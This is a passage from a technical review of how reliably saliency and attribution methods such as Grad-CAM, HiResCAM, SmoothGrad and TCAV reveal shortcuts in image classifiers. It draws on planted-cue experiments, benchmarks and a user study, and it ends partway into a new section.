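Part of the reason may be that these classifiers differed less than BAM's pair. Clark and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture. For the classifier with informative watermarks, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals. This drop is a clear sign of a shortcut, but the classifier evidently still used the animals too, so even a perfect heatmap would have changed only partly. All five methods consistently put slightly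 more heat on the watermark when it had been informative, but the difference was far too small to help someone looking at a single map.

They also repeated the study with the colour code reversed, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers did about equally well. Yet for two methods, Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now reduced the heat in its area instead of increasing it. This result is harder to explain away, and it supports Yang and Kim's suspicion of methods that depend directly on pixel values. Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or the plain gradient map, the two methods that produced the fewest false positives on BAM.

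They present their results as a challenge to the story of the horse and the copyright tag, and they used LRP with the same settings as the horse study. Heat on a tag is weaker evidence than it seemed, though the edited pictures had independently confirmed the tag's effect. In the horse study, LRP also produced different maps of the same photograph for the two classifiers. The classifiers had very different designs, so the comparison isn't as clean as BAM's, but it shows that LRP maps can depend on more than what is visible in the image.

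*XAI-Units* (2025) addresses the missing ground truth differently, by pairing datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known. Some of these models have features that interact or cancel each other out, which BAM's main pair of classifiers was not designed to test.

The closest replication of BAM casts doubt on TCAV, the method that scored highest on it. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained new object and scene classifiers on the BAM pictures, using ResNet-50 and a newer network, EfficientNet-B3. TCAV finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it, then reports the share of pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. This share should be about 0.5 for a concept that doesn't matter, but Schrouff and colleagues found that it was typically near 0 or 1 and flipped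 between them when they retrained the concept direction on resampled pictures. TCAV uses only the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect that is always positive gets the same score as a large one. Their alternative, which measures the size of the effect, gave irrelevant concepts scores close to zero.

They also trained two classifiers on pictures of red and green bars with nothing pasted in, one to recognise the bar's colour and the other to recognise whether it was vertical or horizontal. As with the ovarian follicles, both cues occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap could not separate them.

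## Shortcuts planted in the training data

Training did not encourage either classifier in BAM's main pair to learn a shortcut. Other researchers plant one by adding a cue to the training pictures of one class. They then add or remove the cue to confirm that the trained classifier relies on it, and check whether heatmaps reveal that reliance. The husky classifier was a small example of this method.

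A heatmap can miss a cue that the classifier uses, or raise a false alarm by marking a cue that the classifier ignores. As on BAM, a heatmap that marks the cue is little evidence that the classifier uses it, unless the same method leaves the cue unmarked for a classifier that ignores it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers that use the cue and classifiers that ignore it, then compared their heatmaps.

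### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

The classifiers sorted X-rays of hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, or photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each task, the researchers planted one of three cues in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the children in the pre-puberty group. They then measured reliance by adding the cue to pictures that lacked it:

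spurious score = share of pictures that the classifier moves into the planted class when the cue is added, among those it had put in another class

A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. A high score shows that the cue is sufficient, since in most pictures a pasted tag overrides whatever the bones show. It doesn't show that the tag is necessary, because the network may still recognise many pre-puberty hands without it.

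The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap: the gradient map, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their main comparisons were:

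- *Known cue:* the map from a network that uses the cue, for a picture that contains it, against an ideal map with heat only on the cue. A low value means that the map missed the cue.
- *False alarm:* the map from a normal network for the same picture, against the same ideal map. A high value means that the map marks a cue the network ignores. A second version compares the normal network's map directly with the map from the network that uses the cue.
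- *Cause for concern:* the maps from the two networks for a picture without the cue. A high value means that nothing in the map would alert a user who had only such pictures.

The table shows how closely the maps matched the ideal map when the picture contained a tag.

| Heatmap | Hands, uses tag | Hands, ignores tag | Knees, uses tag | Knees, ignores tag | Dogs, uses tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
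| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The "uses tag" columns support the case for heatmaps. All four methods found the tag moderately well or better in the hand and dog images, and somewhat less well in the knee images. Someone who suspects a tag and looks at images that contain it will probably see heat on it.

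They would probably see heat on the tag even if the network ignored it. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.68 for networks that used the tag and 0.60 for networks that ignored it. For the dogs, the gradient map matched the ideal map better when the network ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation was the best method at finding the tag, but it also produced the strongest false alarms. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with their watermark.

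### A cue that is a property of a region

The maps did much worse with the blurred background than with the tag, and mostly failed to reveal reliance on the blur. For networks that relied on the blur, the similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35. The map from such a network looked more like the normal network's map than the ideal one in all twelve combinations of method and task. For networks that relied on the tag, the map looked more like the ideal one in all twelve.

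Adebayo and colleagues call the blur "non-visible", although it has a location and a careful observer might well notice it. It is hard to find because it is a property of the background rather than a separate thing in it. As with the red and green bars, a heatmap can't separate the blur from other cues in the same pixels.

The measure may account for some of the gap between the tag and blur scores. The ideal map for a tag is almost entirely blank, so a heatmap with little heat away from the tag will match it over most of its area. The ideal map for the blur has heat across the whole background, which the thin, speckled lines of a typical gradient map can hardly match. The low blur scores still show that the maps don't outline the blurred area, but they probably exaggerate how much worse the methods do on the blur than on the tag.

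### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer who inherits a trained network usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues simulate this situation with the cause-for-concern comparison, which uses only pictures without the cue. For the tag, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. The researchers conclude that the maps wouldn't reveal an unknown tag.

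This conclusion is probably right, but the numbers support it less well than the paper suggests. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, 0.32 to 0.42 is mostly weak similarity, so the maps did change when the network had learned the shortcut. The published table also lacks a useful baseline, the similarity between two normal networks trained from different random starting points. A better argument is that, in practice, the engineer has only one network and nothing to compare its map with, and a slightly different pattern of heat on the finger bones wouldn't make her think of a hospital tag.

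An "unknown" cue may be absent from the pictures that someone inspects, or present but unsuspected. The copyright tag in the horse pictures was present but unsuspected, so heat in the corner could draw attention to it. The cause-for-concern comparison covers only the harder case, in which the cue is both unsuspected and absent from the inspected pictures.

The other kinds of explanation in the study had similar problems. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it, and the problem didn't show in the scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand. The researchers also examined a method that cuts pictures into segments and tests those as concepts, so that nobody has to name the cue in advance. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only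 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

For visible cues, the researchers recommend drawing heatmaps for pictures that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue goes with. This is sensible, but anyone who can do it can usually run a better test. If you suspect a hospital tag, you can paste one onto a hundred X-rays and count how many of the network's answers change. The researchers used this test to establish which networks used the tag, and it doesn't raise a false alarm merely because the tag is visible.

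### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog breed classifiers. Each participant saw a classifier's predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other group. The table gives the median ratings.

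| Explanation | Not told, normal classifier | Not told, shortcut classifier | Told, normal classifier | Told, shortcut classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had TCAV and had been warned about the possible signals rejected the shortcut classifier. People who had SmoothGrad gave a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not they had been warned. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations reveals unsuspected signals, and that heatmaps don't reliably reveal even suspected ones.

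The heatmaps may have helped a little. Among people who had not been told about the signals, those with SmoothGrad gave the shortcut classifier a median rating of 3, one point below the normal one, while those without explanations gave both a 4. The paper marks the lower rating as statistically significant, but a 3 would hardly justify withdrawing a classifier. Median ratings on a five-point scale are crude. In the group that knew about the signals but had no explanations, the shortcut classifier got a higher median than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

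### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, defend heatmaps against these results. They asked whether the maps contain any information about an unseen shortcut, whether or not a person could find it. For each of three planted cues (a square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 small networks that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate program, the detector, to tell from a single integrated gradients map which kind of network it came from. They used maps from 70 networks of each kind for training and tested the detector on maps from the remaining 30 of each.

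On dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue. On 3dshapes, which shows solid objects in a room, it was right at least 98% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Even for pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class it went with, the detector was right 59% to 69% of the time on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes, although the researchers could see no obvious difference in the 3dshapes maps.

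Learning a shortcut therefore changes the maps even for unrelated pictures. But the detector learned from thousands of maps labelled by whether the network had that particular shortcut, so whoever trained it had to know the cue already. The engineer needs to discover unknown cues, which the detector doesn't do. A more relevant test would train it on squares and stripes and then check whether it recognised a network that relied on something else. The pictures are also much simpler than X-rays or photographs, and the results on the two collections differ too much to predict how a detector would do on a third.

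Cardozo and colleagues also criticise SSIM. They made ideal maps for two imaginary networks, one that uses a stripe and one that uses the shape. For pictures with the stripe, the two ideal maps mark completely different things, yet their SSIM was 0.990. A map of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map for the stripe. SSIM can evidently be close to 1 for two maps that have nothing relevant in common, at least when most of the picture is blank. The small differences in the tag table could therefore understate the differences in where the heat lies. However, the general finding about false alarms doesn't depend on SSIM, because Clark and colleagues measured the amount of heat directly.

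### Labels that only the cue can predict

The share of the heat that falls on the cue is easier to interpret than SSIM. But it fairly measures a map's correctness only if the network uses nothing but the cue, and a high correlation between cue and label doesn't guarantee this. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) retrained a network on an earlier collection in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. The network did well on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so a map with some heat on the animal would not have been wrong. The same objection applies to the ideal map for the hospital tag, since the network may also have used the bones.

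Zhou and colleagues solve this by destroying the evidence in the rest of the picture:

1. Take photographs of two similar species of bird.
2. Assign each photograph a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
3. Alter part of every photograph with the positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or by blurring, brightening or recolouring a region. Leave the others unchanged.
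4. Train a network on the result.

A network that ignores the alteration can expect to get 50% right. If it gets more than 95% right on the test pictures, its labels must depend on the altered region. In 70 of 100 training runs, the network passed this mark. The researchers then computed

Attr% = (sum of |heat| in the region of the alteration) / (sum of |heat| in the whole picture)

which should be close to 100% however large the region is. None of the five methods (gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a picture adds to the output, averaged over many combinations of visible and hidden parts. It put 69% of its heat on altered regions that covered 40% of the picture on average.

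A map that scattered its heat at random would have scored 40%, so SHAP did find the cue. A rough calculation from these averages gives about 3.3 times as much heat per pixel inside the region as outside it. In this sense the map isn't a miss. But almost a third of the heat fell on pixels that carried no information about the label, and a user would have had no way to know which part of the heat to ignore. (The network's score may have responded slightly to those pixels without changing the label, so perhaps not all of this heat was false.)

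The region where the alteration would appear also has to count as relevant when the alteration is absent. If a watermark always appears along the top edge of positive pictures, an empty top edge is good evidence for the negative label, so heat there is correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that Yang and Kim, among others, often overlook this possibility and may mark correct heat as an error. This is a special case of the negative patterns that made cats evidence against neckties, in which the missing feature has a known location. A missing cat could have been anywhere in the picture.

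### When one region decides whether another matters

Each planted cue so far worked on its own, but the tennis racket classifier used the racket and the person together. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built a test called SMERF for networks that combine regions. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white shapes placed at random on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4).

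The researchers assign the labels by a rule and train a network until it follows the rule almost perfectly. They check this on pictures that differ in only one feature, so they know what each answer depends on. In two "simple" settings, the answer depends on either the large box or the letter alone. In five "complex" settings, it depends on a combination of features. Under one complex rule, if there is no large box, the answer is 1 for the letter B and 0 for A. If there is a large box, the letter doesn't matter, and the answer is 1 only if there is also a small box.

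| Picture | Answer | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter B, small box | 1 | Letter | Small box |
| Letter B, large box | 0 | Large box | Letter |
| Letter B, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | Letter |

The letter looks the same in all three pictures, but it is decisive in the first and irrelevant in the other two. A correct heatmap would have to stop highlighting the letter when the large box is present.

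Kim and colleagues score the maps in two ways. For the overlap score, they take the hottest pixels, equal in number to the pixels in the relevant objects, and compute the intersection over union of the two sets. If the relevant object is the large box, which has 100 pixels, and 60 of the 100 hottest pixels fall inside it, the overlap is 60 / 140 = 0.43. They count a map as correct if its overlap is above 0.5, which here requires at least 67 of the hottest pixels to fall inside the box. They also compute two focus scores, the share of the total heat on the relevant objects and the share on the irrelevant ones. A map succeeds if the relevant share is above 0.5, and fails if the irrelevant share is larger than the relevant one. The irrelevant share measures false alarms directly, while a low relevant share may mean that the heat went to other objects or to the empty background.

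In the simple settings, most of the ten leading methods did reasonably well on average. The gradient map, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation were among the exceptions on the focus scores. Guided backpropagation had been the best at finding the hospital tag, so the ranking of the methods depends on the task and the measure. Even in these settings, methods put some heat on irrelevant objects. The more objects a picture contained, the smaller the share of heat on the relevant ones, although the rule hadn't changed.

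In the complex settings, no method reached an average overlap of 0.5. On the focus scores, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, a related propagation method, narrowly met the threshold on average. Grad-CAM, one of the better methods in the simple settings and on BAM, dropped further. With one exception, every method fell short on some types of picture in every complex setting. Under the rule described above, most methods succeeded on pictures like the first one in the table, and all of them clearly failed on pictures with a large box.

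The individual maps are more confusing than the averages suggest. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object in the published examples, whatever rule the network followed. In one row of examples, the large box looked like the most important object even for a network that used only the letter. The maps do highlight the cues the network used, but they also highlight so many other objects that the maps for different rules look alike. They would give a user almost no help in finding out which rule the network had learned.

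Boxes on a black background are much simpler than a photograph of a tennis match, the kind of picture people designed heatmaps for. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst scores fell further, leaving every method far below the threshold on its worst type of picture, even in the simple settings. The same difficulty with the complex rules appeared in larger networks. These results don't show how often photograph classifiers use such rules, but the racket classifier shows that at least some do.

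### A shortcut that is missing from the picture

In the second picture of the table, the answer is 0 partly because there is no small box, and a heatmap cannot mark a missing box. The same problem can arise with an ordinary mistake. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network often mistook sheep in the test pictures, which had no squares, for cows, because it had learned to recognise sheep by the square.

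For one such sheep, the Grad-CAM map mostly marked the sheep. A user would probably conclude that the network had looked at the right animal and confused it with a similar one. The researchers say this failure is expected, since the square isn't in the picture. In principle, a map could have marked the empty corner as evidence for "cow", as Zhou and colleagues' argument implies. But a user could hardly have learned about a red square from heat on a patch of grass.

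To find the cause, Bacha and George drew the heatmap on a training picture instead. They first measure how much a training picture influences the answer for the test picture:

S = cosine of the angle between the loss gradients for the two pictures

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient here lists how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. If the gradients for two pictures point the same way, a training step that improves the answer for one picture tends to improve it for the other. The derivative of the influence score S with respect to each pixel of the training picture gives a map of which parts make that picture influential. For the most influential picture of a sheep, the heat was mainly on the red square.

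A separate experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, suggests that such maps mark training pixels that affect the network's performance on a related test picture. The researchers kept only the top 20% of a training picture's pixels according to the map, filled in the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the related test picture fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. They also report that in the sheep experiment, the heat on the square increased as they added the square to more of the training pictures of sheep and the network came to rely on it more.

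This approach needs the training data, which people who use somebody else's network often don't have. In the sheep experiment, anyone who looked through the training pictures of sheep would also have noticed the red squares without a heatmap. The method would be more useful for a cue that people overlook. If a red square is the suspected shortcut, the quickest check is to paste one into the corner of the misclassified picture and see whether the answer changes from "cow" to "sheep".

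## A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

In Adebayo and colleagues' study, a network counted as normal if its spurious score was below 0.1, so even the normal networks may have responded slightly to the hospital tag. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this uncertainty in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by cutting connections inside a network so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels can't affect its output. Any heat in those rows is therefore false. CAM stands for class activation map, the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM.

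### Cutting the connections

The researchers started from VGG16, an older design in which convolutional layers compute feature maps and three dense layers turn them into class scores. The first dense layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so it can use a feature in one part of the picture and ignore the same feature elsewhere. They removed the last step that shrinks the feature maps, which left 256 maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then permanently set the first dense layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet.

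Less than nine fourteenths of the image is hidden from the network because the remaining cells have large receptive fields. The top five rows of cells lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, but pixels as far down as row 170 can influence them. Only pixel rows 171 to 224, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

The network still classifies images quite well. The correct label is among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. Its highest-scoring class is correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss is small because the object is usually in the centre of ImageNet photographs.

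### One animal in view and one out of sight

The researchers made two test sets of 100 pictures each, with one picture per kind of animal. Each picture shows one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. These pictures have an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make scenes of one animal on top of another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the blind part.

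They measured the false heat with

μ = √(sum of squared heat in the blind rows) / √(sum of squared heat in the whole picture)

The table shows the average of μ × 100 for Grad-CAM and seven related methods. A correct map would score 0, and a map with the same heat everywhere would score about 49, which is 100 × √(54/224).

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
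| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because μ uses squared values, Grad-CAM's score of about 22 doesn't mean that 22% of its heat is in the part of the image the network can't see. Grad-CAM does less badly there than a flat map would, and EigenCAM does slightly worse. The images are also hard cases, because the lower animal produces the same features that raise the class score when they occur higher up. A strip of bare floor would probably attract less heat.

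AblationCAM's result is surprising because the method measures real changes in the score. It sets one feature map to zero at a time and gives it more weight the more the score drops. But zeroing a map removes the feature from the whole image, so the drop can't show which cells mattered.

### One weight for two cells

Every method in the table except HiResCAM gives each feature map a single weight for all its cells. A feature map with only two cells is enough to show why this causes false heat. Suppose that the map responds to fur, with a value of 2 in the upper cell and 4 in the lower one. The later layers multiply the upper cell by 3 and ignore the lower one, so the class score is

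S = 3 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 6

The derivative of the score is 3 for the upper cell and 0 for the lower one. Grad-CAM averages these to 1.5 and multiplies both cells by the result.

| | Upper cell (used) | Lower cell (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 2 | 4 |
| Derivative of the score | 3 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 |
| HiResCAM | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 × 4 = 0 |

The ignored cell gets twice as much heat as the one that produced the entire score. HiResCAM avoids this by skipping the averaging step. Draelos and Carin (2020), who proposed it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each cell by its own derivative and then add up the feature maps:

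H(i, j) = Σ over k of ∂S/∂A(k, i, j) · A(k, i, j)

Negative totals are set to zero for display, as with Grad-CAM. In the blind network, the derivative is zero for every cell in the bottom nine rows, so HiResCAM can't put heat there. Its score of 0.0 follows from the formula and would be the same for any set of pictures.

Draelos and Carin prove a stronger result for networks with one dense layer after the last feature maps. In these networks, the values of H before negative totals are removed add up to the class score, apart from a constant, as in the example. The proof doesn't cover networks with several dense layers, such as VGG16. In those, HiResCAM could leave out the person holding the racket once the score has reached a ceiling, as a gradient map could.

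HiResCAM also leaves too much of the picture blank for the blind network. Its enlarged map is blank from row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture, although the network can use pixels down to row 170. An animal's legs in rows 89 to 170 could change the class score through cells higher up, but the map would show nothing where the legs are.

### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM can be expected to produce false heat in a simpler network, which has one convolutional layer, a step that shrinks the feature maps, and one linear layer. The weights for the bottom half of the maps are zero, and all the others are random, as they would be before training. If the network has V feature maps and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM heat on any cell is at least

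c · (V − 20)/√V · ‖m‖

Here ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the cell's receptive field, and c is a positive number that depends on the size of the maps and the spread of the random weights. The expected heat is therefore above zero wherever the picture isn't completely black, including in the half the network ignores.

The researchers' conclusion that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the picture with some activity is too strong. The expected heat is an average over many random networks, and in any one of them a given cell has about an even chance of staying blank. This is because their proof shows that the weighted sum for a cell is equally likely to be positive or negative, and Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero.

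The theorem's main limitation, acknowledged in the 2025 summary *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, is that it covers only untrained networks. The VGG16 experiment matters more in practice because it shows the same problem in a trained network.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that Grad-CAM also highlights regions that cannot affect the score in other trained networks. They arranged four photographs in a square and gave each its own final classification step, with no connections to the other three. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class. Grad-CAM maps for the top left photograph's score highlighted both, although only the top left one could have affected that score. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also highlighted both.

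Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did almost perfectly on this test, but it is easy for these methods because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. On BAM, guided backpropagation clearly highlighted a dog that hardly affected the class scores. So a method can pass a test that uses disconnected pixels and still wrongly highlight a cue that is connected but unimportant.

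### False heat on the context

These results show that heat on the context does not prove that the network used the context. Suppose a racket classifier with dense layers has a feature map that responds to mesh, but uses this map only near the centre of the picture, where the racket usually is. Grad-CAM could then colour a wire fence at the edge of the court as well as the strings of the racket. A user would probably suspect a shortcut, but painting out the fence might not change the score at all. In the blind network, replacing the lower animal with anything else would leave every class score unchanged.

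Averaging can also hide context that the network used. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC photographs, using networks with a single dense layer, for which HiResCAM is exact. In one example, the Grad-CAM map suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map also marks other parts of the picture.

They then showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object. For the person class, 65% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 22% favoured HiResCAM. So in these networks, Grad-CAM tends to exaggerate how much of the evidence lies on the object. A user who prefers its maps because they look sensible may be choosing the less accurate method.

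The error can also make a sound classifier look bad. In chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Someone who trusted the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for relying on the wrong part of the body.

### Networks that average their feature maps

Many newer convolutional networks don't have this problem at their last layer. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have the design that Karjauv analysed, in which the network averages each of its last feature maps (global average pooling) and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. Every cell of a feature map therefore has the same derivative, which is the map's weight in the linear layer divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change identical derivatives, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps for such networks, as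 Draelos and Carin prove.

In the two-cell example, suppose the network averages the cells and multiplies the result by 3. The score is 3 × (2 + 4)/2 = 9, and the derivative is 1.5 for both cells. Both methods give the upper cell a heat of 3 and the lower cell a heat of 6, which correctly add up to the score. Grad-CAM also gave 3 and 6 for the network that ignored the lower cell. Someone who saw only this map, and didn't know how the network computes the score from the cells, couldn't tell whether the lower cell contributed two thirds of the score or none of it.

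*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports strikingly similar Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and attributes the similarity to the network's small final grid (7 by 7 cells). Global average pooling, which MobileNetV2 normally includes, is a better explanation. Even on a grid of two cells, the two methods disagree completely when the later layers ignore one cell.

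The blind-region experiment therefore isn't evidence against Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet. Rao and colleagues found the error in a ResNet-152 only after replacing its global pooling with a separate step for each photograph. Grad-CAM's good results with a ResNet-50 on BAM are consistent with this.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) provide further support in *Do Explanations Explain?*. They started with images of random noise and used optimisation to add two patches. One raised the score for a chosen class. The other raised the score for a different class but left the chosen class's score unchanged, whether or not the first patch was there. In maps for the chosen class, the ineffective patch's share of the total heat was 0.135 for Grad-CAM, 0.452 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.835 for the gradient map. They suggest that Grad-CAM's heat on this patch may come from its low resolution.

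The protection applies only to the last layer. People sometimes draw these maps from earlier layers to get finer detail, but the derivatives there can differ from cell to cell, and averaging them can again colour cells that don't matter. When Khakzar and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM++ on a ResNet, the relative heat on the ineffective patch was between 0.8 and 0.91 for the three earlier layers they tried, about twice the value for the last layer.

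Even at the last layer, a cell's exact contribution to the score isn't the same as context reliance. Suppose the cells over the person contribute 6 points to the score for "tennis racket". If someone replaces the person with more of the court, those cells will compute new features, which may still contribute 5 points. Removing the person would then lower the score by only 1 point through those cells. The total drop could also exceed 6 points, because the cells over the racket may have the person in their receptive fields too.

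## Context carried in the features at the object's location

False heat on the context can make someone suspect a shortcut that doesn't exist, but a heatmap can also hide a real shortcut. If the cells over the racket have the person in their receptive fields, part of their contribution to the score may come from the person, yet the heatmap will colour the racket.

### How the surroundings get into a cell

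A convolutional layer computes each cell from a small window of cells in the layer below, typically 3 by 3. Two such layers make a cell depend on 5 by 5 pixels, because every cell in its window has a window of its own. Steps that shrink the grid speed up this growth. If neighbouring cells in one layer are J pixels apart and have receptive fields R pixels wide, a window of k by k cells gives the next layer receptive fields with a width of

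R + (k − 1) · J

For VGG16, the network in the blind-region experiment, this works out as follows:

| Last convolutional layer of | Distance between cells (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Block 3 | 4 | 40 |
| Block 4 | 8 | 92 |
| Block 5 | 16 | 196 |

A cell in the last of these layers can respond to a region 196 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. When Grad-CAM enlarges the grid, it puts the cell's heat on a block only about 16 pixels wide. The 196-pixel receptive field is an outer limit, though, and a trained network may make little use of its edges.

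Transformers can mix distant content much sooner. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and describes each one with a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each token with all the others and adds a weighted mixture of them to it:

new t(i) = t(i) + Σ over j of a(i, j) · v(j)

Here v(j) is information computed from token j, and the weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to 1 for each i. Real networks run several such mixtures in parallel. If the racket's token gives most of its weight to the person's tokens, then after a single layer it contains information about the person, however far the person is from the racket, but it still occupies the racket's place in the grid.

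A small example shows how context carried in an object's features affects a heatmap. Suppose a convolutional network's last feature map has two cells, the left covering an image block with a racket and the right covering a block with a person. Each cell's value is the evidence for a racket in its own block plus four times the evidence for a person in the block to its right. The class score is the sum of the two values.

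| Version | Cell over racket | Cell over person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Racket only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the original photograph, Grad-CAM puts all its heat on the racket, so the context share is zero. But the context reliance is 5 − 1 = 4, and the object reliance is 5 − 4 = 1. The map correctly attributes all five points to the left cell, but it doesn't show where that cell's content came from. If someone erases the racket, the heat stays on the empty spot where the racket was.

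The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from cells to the pixels beneath them "a huge leap of trust", but considers it roughly justified because convolutional networks preserve localised information from layer to layer. How closely the cells match those pixels depends on the trained network, so it has to be measured.

### Which pixels drive a single cell

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the match between cells and pixels directly. They chose one cell of a network's last feature maps and changed the image in many small gradient steps to move the cell's values towards zero. The pixels that changed most are those that most easily influence the cell. Once blurred, the changes form a map for that cell alone, which can be compared with the block of pixels underneath it.

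In such maps for a ResNet-101 and a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on a small part of the animal, such as its head or an ear, while others depended on much of its body and the surrounding background. In face recognition networks, the cells of a shallow network depended on areas close to their own blocks, while cells in the top row of deeper networks depended on the centre of the face.

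Zhang and Günther conclude that the assumption behind Grad-CAM fails in deeper networks. Their maps are good evidence that it can fail, but they cover only a few example pictures, so we don't know how often or by how much. Like a gradient map, their method finds the pixels that would have the most effect if changed, which aren't necessarily the ones that supplied the evidence.

Karjauv's results suggest that background cells also contain information about the object in networks based on vision transformers. Covering the object reduced the activation of those cells by 52.4 to 53.4 percentage points. Karjauv advises caution about such figures because covering part of a picture also makes it unlike the training pictures.

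### The same object without its surroundings

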